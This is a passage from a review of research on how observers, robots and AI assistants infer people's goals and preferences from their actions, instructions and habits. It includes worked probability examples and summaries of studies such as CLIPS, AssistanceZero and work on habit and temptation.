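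*LESS is More* (2020) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that a more accurate model of behaviour gives more accurate inference. In its test, simulated people follow one of two models of choice, and an observer uses either the same model or the other one. This hypothesis may not conflict with Milli and Dragan's warning. An observer with exactly the right model and the right starting belief can't be beaten on average, but the warning concerns the choice between models that are both somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also offer some reassurance in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, where they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

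In a test with real players, too, the best predictor wasn't the most useful model. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to help someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without being shown the plan. The training needed a simulated builder, and the paper compared eight. Two that chose nearly optimal moves predicted people's moves poorly. The best predictor imitated recordings of five people, but its small errors accumulated and it worked too slowly, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes while people finished 95%. Builders that combined imitation with planning predicted people's moves slightly less well, but they finished about as much of the house as people did and seemed to produce the best assistants.

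Real players who worked with one of these assistants needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to copy a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong ones. The programmer would want the same response if she meant her one corrected date as an example for the other nine. The assistant learned to do this by practising with a fairly realistic builder, without Laidlaw and colleagues programming it to treat corrections as examples. This suggests that a designer can sometimes avoid choosing between a literal and a pragmatic default by training the assistant on how people behave.

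### Learning how each person teaches

An observer who sees the same person repeatedly can learn how she teaches. In *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) propose that a robot do this by keeping a joint belief about both what the person wants and which teaching strategy she uses, and updating it after every act.

In one example, a robot has to sort screws into short and long, and a person points to one short screw at a time. A careful teacher tends to point to the longest screw that still counts as short, while a casual one points to any short screw.

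For example, suppose there are ten screws, from 1 to 10 millimetres long. The longest "short" screw is either 5 or 10 millimetres, with equal probability, and the person is equally likely to be careful or casual. She points to the 5-millimetre screw. If she is careful, the limit must be 5, because she would otherwise have pointed to the 10-millimetre one. If she is casual, the limit is 5 with probability 2/3. Overall, the robot should be 92% sure that the limit is 5 and 77% sure that she is careful. Then she points to the 3-millimetre screw, which a careful teacher would never do. The robot now knows that she is casual, and its confidence that the limit is 5 should fall to 80%. A robot committed to reading her as careful could not have revised its earlier conclusion.

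Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 people with somewhat noisier versions of these strategies. The robot that learned each person's strategy made fewer sorting mistakes than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone, and fewer than a robot that averaged over the two strategies without updating how likely each was. When 90% of people taught carefully and the robots wrongly started from even odds, the averaging robot did worse than one that assumed everyone was careful, but the learning robot eventually did as well as one that knew each person's strategy from the start. After a single act, learning and averaging give the same answer, so the robot's initial belief about strategies still serves as a default.

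In a second simulation, simulated people demonstrated routes across a grid, with strategies that ranged from favouring low-reward squares to favouring high-reward ones. The learning robot chose better routes than robots that assumed either extreme. However, Losey and O'Malley did not include a robot that assumed the middle of the range, which is the ordinary noisy-choice rule, so the simulation doesn't show that learning a person's strategy works better than the usual literal default. They also did not test the method on real people. They assume that each person keeps to one strategy, but the players who seemed to switch between teaching and playing within a single game don't fit that assumption well. They suggest that the robot could handle such changes by gradually forgetting old evidence.

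Language models seem to adjust less readily to a literal speaker. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models still chose the pragmatic reading in 70% to 92% of cases after feedback suggested that the speaker was being literal.

### Lowering confidence when nothing fits

When a person's act concerns something the observer has never considered, both readings are wrong. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues describe someone who pushes a robot arm away from her body while it carries a cup. The push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table. If the robot's model includes distance from the table but not from people, the robot will conclude that she wants the cup carried low.

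Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to achieve what the robot thinks she wanted. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pressed straight down with less effort. The robot estimates

β = k / (2 × [size of her push² − size of the easiest push²])

where the easiest push is the smallest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push (seven, for an arm with seven joints). Suppose the easiest push has a size of 3. If hers has a size of 3.2, β is about 2.8, and the correction probably concerns something the robot knows about. If hers has a size of 5, β is only 0.22, and she probably meant something else.

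A low β here mainly means that the robot has no good explanation for what she did, not that she chose carelessly. Bobu and colleagues use recorded pushes to estimate how likely a correction with a given β is to be relevant, and the robot learns in proportion to that probability. It learns as much as an ordinary robot would if the correction is certainly relevant, and nothing if it is certainly irrelevant.

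A study tested this with 12 people, who corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in two of the four tasks. In the other two, lowering the robot's confidence significantly reduced the gap between the path it took and the path it should have taken. When the model included the feature, the gap was not significantly different from that of a robot that treated every push as relevant. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that lowered its confidence, and no clear difference in how well it completed or understood the task. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a small disadvantage of lowering confidence. The robot had also learned to recognise irrelevant pushes from corrections to the same few features, so unfamiliar kinds of correction might be harder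 for it to detect.

Lowering confidence in an input keeps a system from learning the wrong thing, but the system still doesn't know what the person meant. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020), the next step depends on the stakes. A robot can ignore the input if it already knows the task and is only accommodating preferences, but it should stop and ask if misunderstanding the goal would be serious. An assistant could likewise ask the programmer whether to change the other nine dates. Answering would take her a few seconds and settle what she meant.

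The assistant may not detect that it needs to ask. According to Bobu, the method's greatest drawback is that a wrong hypothesis can sometimes explain the input perfectly well. If the programmer changed one date because a particular client needed that format, her edit would look just like the start of a general clean-up, and the assistant would remain confident. If it saw more of her edits, in more varied places, a single wrong explanation would be less likely to fit them all.

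## Separating what an instruction asks for from the preference it reveals

If the programmer types "use this date format everywhere", she is clearly telling the assistant something. But the assistant still has to make two judgments, and it can get one right and the other wrong. The first is what she wants done now, because "everywhere" may or may not include the old invoices. The second is what her words imply about later occasions, because she may like that format in general, or one client may insist on it.

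### Using the speaker's actions to complete a vague instruction

When people make a request, they leave out whatever they expect the listener to see. Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" usually means the door she is heading for, not the one she has just walked past. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models how an observer might combine words and actions in this way. A person and a robot share a maze with four coloured gems, and the person wants one of them. Locked doors block the way to some gems, and each door opens only with a key of the same colour. The robot can fetch keys and open doors, but only the person can pick up a gem.

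The model treats the two as a single agent with one goal and one plan. The observer starts by giving each gem the same probability and then updates it:

P(gem | words, actions) ∝ P(gem) × P(words | gem) × P(actions | gem)

The actions follow the noisy-choice rule. To estimate the probability of the words, a program finds the best plan for reaching the gem and picks out the steps worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. GPT-3, an early large language model, then supplies the probability that someone with those steps in mind would use those words.

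In one maze, the person can reach the green gem without help. The red gem is nearer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearer to a blue door. She says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Suppose she would never say this if she wanted the green or red gem, and would be equally likely to say it if she wanted the yellow or blue one. The probability that she wants the yellow gem is then 1/2, and the same is true of the blue gem. Suppose her next step is one that people take with probability 0.8 on the way to the blue gem and 0.2 on the way to the yellow one. The probability that she wants the blue gem then rises to 0.8.

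Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 Americans, half of whom saw the instruction as well as the movements. Before anyone moved, participants who had read the instruction gave the right gem a probability of 0.51 on average, compared with 0.23 for the others. By the middle of the scene the figures were 0.56 and 0.44, and by the end 0.94 and 0.92. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.965 with an instruction and 0.925 without one. Observers therefore mostly learned early from the instruction what they would have learned later from the actions. Learning it early is very useful to an assistant, because there may be little left to help with once the actions have made the goal obvious.

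In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the observer is the robot itself. The system, CLIPS, updates its beliefs on the person's words and actions but not on its own actions. An outsider who sees the robot standing still can reasonably infer that the team doesn't need its help. If the robot reasoned the same way about itself, it would take its own inaction as evidence that its help wasn't needed.

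CLIPS then chooses the plan with the lowest expected number of steps, given the goals the person might have. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door. There are two red doors, and only one leads to both of the gems she might want. Suppose the two gems are equally likely. Opening the first door would put her 5 steps from one gem but 25 from the other, an average of 15. Opening the second would put her 9 steps from either. So the robot should open the second door, even though it doesn't know which gem she wants.

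The CLIPS assistant may do more than a person literally asks for. When a person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, CLIPS fetched both. In a simulated household, a person put three plates on the table and asked for "the forks and knives", so the robot had to work out that she wanted three of each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems and 25 household ones. They also asked 100 people to judge the maze problems. These are the maze results:

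| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its help that was right | Share of the right help that it gave | Length of plan, relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Same model, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Same model, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, done efficiently | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
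| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

The literal version and the words-only version received the same sentence, but the words-only version did much better because it inferred which goal would have led the person to say it. Adding the person's actions gave a smaller but still considerable improvement. In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

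These tests favoured CLIPS because the simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and the system had a complete list of possible goals (four gems or up to a dozen chores). GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, was given only the last frame of each scene, so its poor score is weak evidence about current models. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call adding this ability an obvious next step.

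### How well language models grasp what people leave out

Nobody can list every goal that a user of a general assistant might have. Language models don't need such a list, so it matters whether they can make similar inferences. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested three models on 20 problems adapted from the CLIPS mazes. Twelve of the instructions left out something important or had more than one possible meaning. Fifty-two students identified the person's goal 80% of the time. GPT-4o scored 50% with much the same briefing as the students, and 85% when it also had seven worked examples and some extra rules, one of which told it to infer which gem the person wanted even from unclear instructions. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 60% to 80%, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B from 5% to 30%. GPT-4o's final lead over the students amounts to only about one problem. The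 examples and rules had a far larger effect, which suggests that the two stronger models could make these inferences but often didn't without that help.

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained small models to reason about what the speaker would have said if she had meant something else, which is how Grice's reader works out what the reference letter implies. The models wrote their own practice problems and marked their own answers. Two versions of Qwen3 gained an average of about 5.4 and 5.5 percentage points across three tests of implied meaning, and the larger one came within a point of human performance on each test. Some of the gain came from practice alone. On a test of indirect yes-or-no answers, the larger version scored 82.7% before training, 84.3% after similar training that didn't mention alternatives, and 86.5% after the full method. Each figure has a standard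 error of about 1.5 points, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the comparison with alternatives added.

A listener who infers an implied meaning should be able to drop it when it proves wrong. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, models often kept relying on implied meanings with a speaker who turned out to be literal, even though they saw what the speaker had wanted after each attempt. The models built structures from coloured blocks. If a speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it, the natural guess is that the yellow stack should also be three blocks high. One speaker, Pia, always meant what her instructions implied, but with the other, Lisa, the natural guess was wrong for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions.

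The models first rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's confidence was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.28 points lower, and Claude Opus 4.5's was only 0.1 points lower. When instructions were complete, their confidence was the same for both speakers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini therefore seem to have learned to rely on what Lisa says but not on what her words would normally imply.

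In a second experiment, the models could ask a question instead of guessing. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If a model's guess is right with probability p, guessing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. Asking and then building correctly is worth 5, so the model should ask whenever p is below 3/4. Over Pia's twelve incomplete instructions, always making the natural guess earns 120 points and always asking earns 60. Over Lisa's twelve, the natural guesses lose 40 points, while asking still earns 60. A good player would stop asking Pia questions and learn to ask Lisa nearly every time.

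| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models did this. GPT-5.1's ratings showed the most doubt about Lisa, yet it never asked her a question. Gemini asked about nearly every gap, regardless of who left it. When comparing the two speakers, the models noted that Pia was easier to follow, but they wrongly said this was because Lisa left out more details than Pia did. Lisa is harder to follow because her gaps don't mean what gaps usually mean, so an assistant that drew the same conclusion about a real user like her would misunderstand that user.

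The human results are only loosely comparable. In a related experiment, people who asked at least one question did so in 37% of trials with the literal speaker and 28% with the pragmatic one. But they received no answers and faced no penalty for asking, so we don't know how well they would have played for points. The three models also date from 2025.

Everyday requests can depend on the speaker's unstated preferences as well as their habits of speech. Someone who asks an assistant to "delete old documents to free up space", for example, would not want to lose a file that has no backup. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. However, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the score is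 useful for comparing models but doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong.

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the work turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself.

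The main example is a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the records, most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that does just what she asked will charge customers twice. She doesn't know about this problem, so she hasn't implied that the agent should avoid it, and asking why she chose those words would not reveal it. The agent has to ask what she is trying to achieve and then check whether the instruction would achieve it, which means treating the instruction as a means to an end.

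Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. When eight leading models received the owner's partial instruction instead of the full specification, the share of tasks in which they met all five requirements fell by between 53 percentage points (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 67. A large drop was likely, since none of the partial instructions covered more than two requirements. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence about what the task needed raised their scores by 16 to 34 points compared with telling them to follow it literally. They still scored well below their results with the full specification. A common failure was to fix the case the user had reported but miss the general rule behind it.

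An assistant that can't infer what is missing could ask, but agents often don't. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents respected constraints less when the instructions left those constraints unclear, and that they seldom asked for clarification. According to *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents that search the web and write reports may answer a broader or different question when a query is vague, usually without mentioning that anything was missing. The user may then get a well-sourced answer and not realize that it addresses the wrong question.

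### What the choice of words says about next time

Once an assistant knows which flight a customer wants, it can book it. Whether it should book a similar one next month is harder to say. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, point out that the words themselves carry evidence about this, because the customer could have referred to the same flight in other ways. They model a speaker who has two aims, getting the right option now and describing what she likes:

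P(words | preference) = α × P(words, if chosen to pick out the right option) + (1 − α) × P(words, if chosen to describe the preference)

Here α measures how nearsighted the speaker is, from 0, where she cares only about conveying what she likes, to 1, where she cares only about the present choice. It is different from the α in the rational speech act model.

Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is the only JetBlue flight on the list and also the most expensive. She could just as well have called it "the expensive flight". The assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer JetBlue or to prefer expensive flights, perhaps because they tend to be more comfortable. Either preference would lead her to choose this flight, so the assistant can't infer from her choice which one she has.

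If she only wants to identify the flight, she uses each description half the time, regardless of her preference. If she is describing what she likes, she names the airline 90% of the time if she likes JetBlue and 10% of the time if she likes expensive flights. At α = 0.5, the probability that she says "the JetBlue flight" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if she likes JetBlue, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3 if she likes expensive flights. When the assistant hears "the JetBlue flight", its belief that she likes JetBlue should rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

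| α | What the speaker is trying to do | Belief that she likes JetBlue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only pick out this flight | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Both, in equal measure | 0.7 |
| 0 | Only describe what she likes | 0.9 |

An assistant sets α to 1 if it treats the sentence purely as a command, and in effect sets it to 0 if it stores every request as a preference.

The other flights on the list also affect how much an instruction reveals. If they were all JetBlue flights, naming the airline would not help to pick one out, so a customer who only wanted to identify a flight would rarely name it. Suppose she would do so 10% of the time, whichever airline she prefers. At α = 0.5, the JetBlue fan now names the airline with probability 0.5 and the other customer with probability 0.1, so the assistant should be 83% sure that a customer who names JetBlue likes it. Words that aren't needed to identify the present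 choice are better evidence of a standing preference, much as a movement that achieves nothing physical is better evidence of a message. A customer who asks for "the 9.40 flight" because three flights differ only in their departure times has probably revealed very little about when she likes to travel.

Later choices can resolve ambiguity about the preference behind an instruction. If the JetBlue flight is the cheapest next month and she still takes it, she probably doesn't prefer expensive flights, however she words the request.

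Lin and colleagues collected data on this by pairing online workers in a flight-booking game. One player, the customer, received an invented set of eight preferences, such as liking one airline or disliking stops. She saw three flights and described the one she wanted. On each new list of flights, the other player could guess her choice or ask for another description, and both lost points for a wrong guess. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some described only the flight in question ("i like the flight that is $64"), others described the customer's preferences at length, and many did a bit of both.

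The researchers then tested how often a model's inferred preferences picked the right flight from new lists of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time. With α at 1, the model learned only from which flight the words referred to, and it was right 52.8% of the time. With α at 0.5, which combined this reading with one that treated the words as descriptions, accuracy rose to 59.1%, a relative gain of 12%. But reading the words only as descriptions, with α at 0, already gave 57.8%, so most of the gain came from treating words as descriptions and little from combining the two readings. Words helped most when the model had seen few messages, because customers tended to repeat the same strong preferences, while each new choice revealed something about all eight.

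These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from models built on BERT, a small early language model. The part that worked out which flight a customer meant was right only 74% of the time, and the test used only the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The game's design probably matters more than the models. Customers earned more if the other player learned their tastes, so they had good reason to describe those tastes. Someone booking a flight for Tuesday may have no such reason, and her α is probably closer to 1.

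Lin and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 for every message. Choosing the better of the two pure readings in each round would have raised accuracy to 62.9%, but that choice requires already knowing the customer's preferences. They leave open how to interpret a message such as "i like the cheap jetblue flight", in which "jetblue" may express a taste or just identify the flight. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses a more recent flight task from Qiu and colleagues, in which models get five rounds of choices to learn from. That task can't show whether newer models resolve this ambiguity, because models learn from which flight a user chose rather than how she asked for it.

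### Instructions, descriptions and how far ahead the speaker is thinking

A listener doesn't have to fix α in advance if the form of the message shows how far ahead the speaker is thinking. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of a guide advising tourists who are picking mushrooms. She can instruct a tourist to take the spotted red mushroom, or describe a feature's value by saying that spots are worth one point. The instruction is useless in a patch without that mushroom, while the description still helps there but may not identify the best mushroom in the tourist's current patch.

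Which is better depends on the horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit with only this advice:

value of advice = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

Suppose an instruction earns 2 points in this patch and an average of 0 in later ones, while a description earns 1.5 now and 1 in each later patch. The instruction is better for a tourist visiting only one patch, by 2 points to 1.5. The description is better over two patches, with an average of 1.25 points per patch to the instruction's 1, and over four, with 1.125 to 0.5. So 1/H, where H is the number of patches visited, has much the same function as Lin's α.

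A listener can use this to infer what the guide had in mind. An instruction suggests that she was thinking about this patch, so he should be cautious about applying it elsewhere. A description suggests that she expected him to manage on his own. The listener in Sumers and colleagues' model considers every combination of horizon and reward function instead of having to settle on one, as the uncertain observer in the park did with teaching and the grass.

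In the experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists, choosing their messages from menus. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four, and 96 of the 99 used both. Sumers and colleagues then measured how many points per patch different listeners would earn in later patches. A literal listener earned 0.79. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that was given the true horizon earned 0.93. The listener that inferred the horizon from the message earned 0.94. Inferring the horizon may have worked slightly better than being given it because people didn't always choose messages that suited the true horizon.

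Pragmatic reading did better here than in the coloured-tile game, where Milli and Dragan found no detectable benefit from it even with people who were trying to teach. The menus probably explain part of the difference, since the listener knew every message the guide could have chosen. An assistant reading a typed request doesn't know which of the countless alternatives the person considered. The researchers also used the same messages to tune the listener's assumption about how carefully people chose.

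In the model, a guide who cares only about the tourist's points sometimes exaggerates, for example by claiming that spots are worth two points when they are worth one. Participants often chose the true description even though the exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more. This should make people easier to learn from, because a listener can take their descriptions of a preference more at face value than the model assumes.

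Comments on what a learner has just done are a third kind of evidence. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) treats "Good job" as a sign that the speaker values the features of that behaviour, and uses the positive or negative tone of each comment to update an estimate of the speaker's preferences.

A person can also show what she likes by choosing the examples herself. Most systems that learn from comparisons present two options and ask which is better. Such a system doesn't know the answer in advance, so each question can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average. Someone who knows what she wants can choose a pair that rules out three quarters of them. In simulations in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), a learner needed about half as many rounds when an ideal teacher chose the pairs.

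The teacher loses part of this advantage if she doesn't know what the learner has already understood. Mirenzi and Admoni describe a family teaching a robot to lay the table. One person shows it where the cutlery goes on Monday, another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday, and then the first, who wasn't there, teaches it about the mug again. In simulations with four teachers taking turns, such repetition wasted some lessons.

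Their remedy is for the learner to show the teacher a pair of its own, chosen either to summarise its beliefs or to best correct what the teacher probably believes about it. In a study with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated second teacher, the learner ended up closer to the true preferences when it gave corrections than when it gave summaries or nothing. The participants themselves taught better after a correction than after nothing, but no better than after a summary.

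A booking assistant could use the same idea by telling the customer that it now assumes she prefers JetBlue in general. If she had mentioned JetBlue only to identify a flight, she could correct the assistant in a few words. If the assistant didn't tell her, she might never notice the mistake, because it would have booked the right flight either way.

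## Allowing for habit

A customer who books JetBlue every month may like the airline, or she may book it out of habit. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, argue that a habit can be triggered without a goal. If her bookings are habitual, an assistant that treats each one as a fresh choice will overestimate how much she likes JetBlue.

### Testing for habit

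The classic test for habit is to make the result of an act less valuable and see whether the person keeps doing the act. In one test in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024), people pressed a button to earn sweet or savoury snacks, then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two. Someone who presses to get the snack should then press less for the one she is full of, while someone who presses out of habit should carry on as before. A related test breaks the link between the act and its result, for example by paying people whether or not they press.

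Another approach is to change the situation. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a person has walked the same way home from work either twice or eight times when a shortcut opens. If she just wants to get home quickly, she should take the shortcut. If she keeps to her usual route, habit is one explanation, though she may not have noticed the shortcut. Moving someone to an unfamiliar place also helps separate habits from tastes, because habits depend on familiar cues and should weaken there, while tastes should stay much the same.

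These tests have worked better with animals than with people. Nebe and colleagues found only one laboratory study in which longer training made people keep responding for something they no longer wanted, and two larger studies failed to replicate it. They suspect that the training is usually too short, and that the change in value is so obvious that people stop and think. The tests also differ in whom they classify as habitual. When Nebe and colleagues gave six of them to 220 people, scores based on choices were almost uncorrelated, and the largest correlation between scores based on response times was 0.20. An assistant that notices one habit therefore has little reason to conclude that the user is habitual in general.

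### How repetition can look like desire

Psychologists disagree about whether a habit is evidence that the person once liked the result. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces the disagreement to two laws that Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago. His law of effect holds that people repeat what has been rewarded, so a habit would show what they used to enjoy. His law of exercise holds that people tend to repeat what they have done, rewarded or not. In that case, someone who took the bus for months while her car was off the road might keep taking it without ever having liked it.

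Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig built a model of the second kind in 2019 and used simulations to show that repetition alone could reproduce many known features of habit. As Shenhav put it in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), "repeating an action will lead you to do that more". In a simple version, each repetition closes a tenth of the gap between the habit's present strength and its full strength of 1:

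new strength = old strength + 0.1 × (1 − old strength)

The habit's strength is 0.1 after one repetition, 0.19 after two and 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88 after twenty. Doing something else reduces it by a tenth. The formula doesn't include reward.

The person's behaviour then depends on both what she wants and what she is used to doing. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, take a weighted sum of the two to make simulated people more lifelike, and give habit more weight when a person is stressed or mentally overloaded. An observer can make a similar change to the noisy-choice rule:

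P(act | reward function, past acts) ∝ exp(β × reward of the act + w × habit strength of the act)

where w is the weight of habit.

Suppose a woman has bought coffee at the same station kiosk on 20 mornings, so her habit strength is 0.88 for coffee and 0 for tea. The kiosk then changes its beans, and she would now enjoy tea one unit more than coffee. If β is 1 and w is 3, coffee still has an advantage of 3 × 0.88 − 1 = 1.64, so she buys it 84% of the time. She has a 43% chance of buying it on all of the next five mornings. Her coffee habit weakens only when she happens to buy tea, and five teas in a row would reduce her chance of buying coffee to 34%. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* describes a similar model in which habits fade more slowly than they form, so her coffee habit could last longer under that model.

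An observer who knows about the new beans might think it equally likely that she now prefers coffee by one unit or tea by one unit. If she then buys five more coffees, a model without a habit term will make him 99% sure that she prefers coffee. With the habit term he should be only 67% sure, because she would probably have bought several coffees anyway. Breaking a strong habit is better evidence of what someone wants than keeping to it. If she instead buys a single tea, he should be 86% sure that she prefers tea, compared with 73% without the habit term.

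The observer can't estimate w from an unbroken run of coffees at one kiosk. Suppose one customer prefers coffee by two units and forms no habits, so her w is 0. Another prefers tea by one unit, but her w is 3 and her coffee habit is at full strength. Coffee has an advantage of 2 for both, so each buys it with probability 88%. As long as neither breaks the run, watching for more mornings won't help him tell them apart. This is another case of the general limit on inferring wants from behaviour alone. Their first visit to an unfamiliar kiosk would help, because the second customer has no habit there yet. She would buy coffee only 27% of the time, while the first would still buy it 88% of the time.

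If a customer sometimes switches drinks, the order of her purchases can help show whether she is choosing from habit or taste. Economists have long studied how to separate the two, and *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) calls this the central difficulty in measuring how far past choices affect later ones. If only her tastes matter, she is as likely to buy coffee, coffee, tea, tea as coffee, tea, coffee, tea. But if buying a drink makes it one unit more attractive the next day, then among weeks that start with coffee, the first order is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the second, however much she likes either drink. Runs can also have other causes, such as a spell of cold weather. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) notes that shoppers may also stay with a brand because switching has a cost.

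In these economic models, a habit is also part of what the person wants, because her past choices change how much she values her options today. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that economists and machine-learning researchers both usually assume that people maximise expected reward. If habit is part of what she wants, an assistant should bring her the coffee she is used to. The view that habit is only a push towards the familiar can predict exactly the same purchases, but it implies that the assistant should bring her tea.

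Nebe and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they measured liking separately from choice. Over five days, people learned how many points each of eight shapes was worth. When two shapes were worth the same, people chose one more often because it usually appeared beside a worse shape, while the other usually appeared beside a better one. When the two later appeared together, people tended to pick the one they had chosen more often, though they did not rate it as more likeable. The effect of past choices was about a tenth as large as the effect of points. In another task, people were told which shape to pick and earned no rewards. Repetition again affected later choices but not ratings, though the effect on choices was only just statistically significant.

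This suggests that an observer should include habit when predicting what someone will do but leave it out when working out what she wants. But the evidence is not strong. In the model comparison that Nebe and colleagues planned in advance, a model with rewards and no habit term fitted most people better, and the combined model was clearly better for only about 8%. When they later added another version of the combined model, that version fitted almost everyone best.

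### Asking people why they acted

If asked why she buys coffee, the woman at the kiosk may underestimate the role of habit. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood tested how well people can answer such questions. They first asked coffee drinkers why they drank it, and people gave tiredness about twice as much weight as habit, according to the researchers' article for CNN (2022). They then tracked 112 American students' coffee drinking and tiredness for a week. The students were somewhat more likely to drink coffee when tired, but habit was an equally strong influence.

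An experiment with 809 adults produced a similar result for whether people helped a stranger, which participants put down to their mood. People still overlooked habit when they were paid to be accurate and when they explained other people's behaviour, so the error is probably not just an attempt to look good.

Asking people why they acted is therefore not a reliable way to detect a habit. An assistant that believed the coffee drinkers might recommend going to bed earlier, which would leave the habit in place. Asking bystanders, or training a system on their explanations, would not help much either. But the study tested what people know about the causes of their behaviour, not about their wants. Someone who wrongly blames tiredness may still be right that she would rather have tea. So "Which would you like from now on?" is probably a better question than "Why did you buy that?"

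### False beliefs and temptation

People can also act against their preferences even when no habit is involved. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Its model infers a person's preferences together with any false beliefs they have and how easily they give in to temptation.

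To represent temptation, the model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay before it arrives and k is how steeply the person discounts the future. Suppose Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6, and her k is 1. When the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is five, the doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the meal is worth 10/6 = 1.67, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, she goes in, because the doughnut is now worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 3.33.

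Evans and colleagues call Alice naive because she did not foresee that she would change her mind. Her route still shows what she wanted at the start, since she walked past the turning for a closer branch of the doughnut shop. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, has the same preferences but knows what would happen, so she avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café. Her route also leads towards a closed noodle shop, so she may instead have wanted noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop closed. The model allows for both explanations unless it has evidence about what she knew.

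In the main test of whether choosing something most often means liking it best, the model was given three trips by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version that left out temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could treat the café visit only as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the café.

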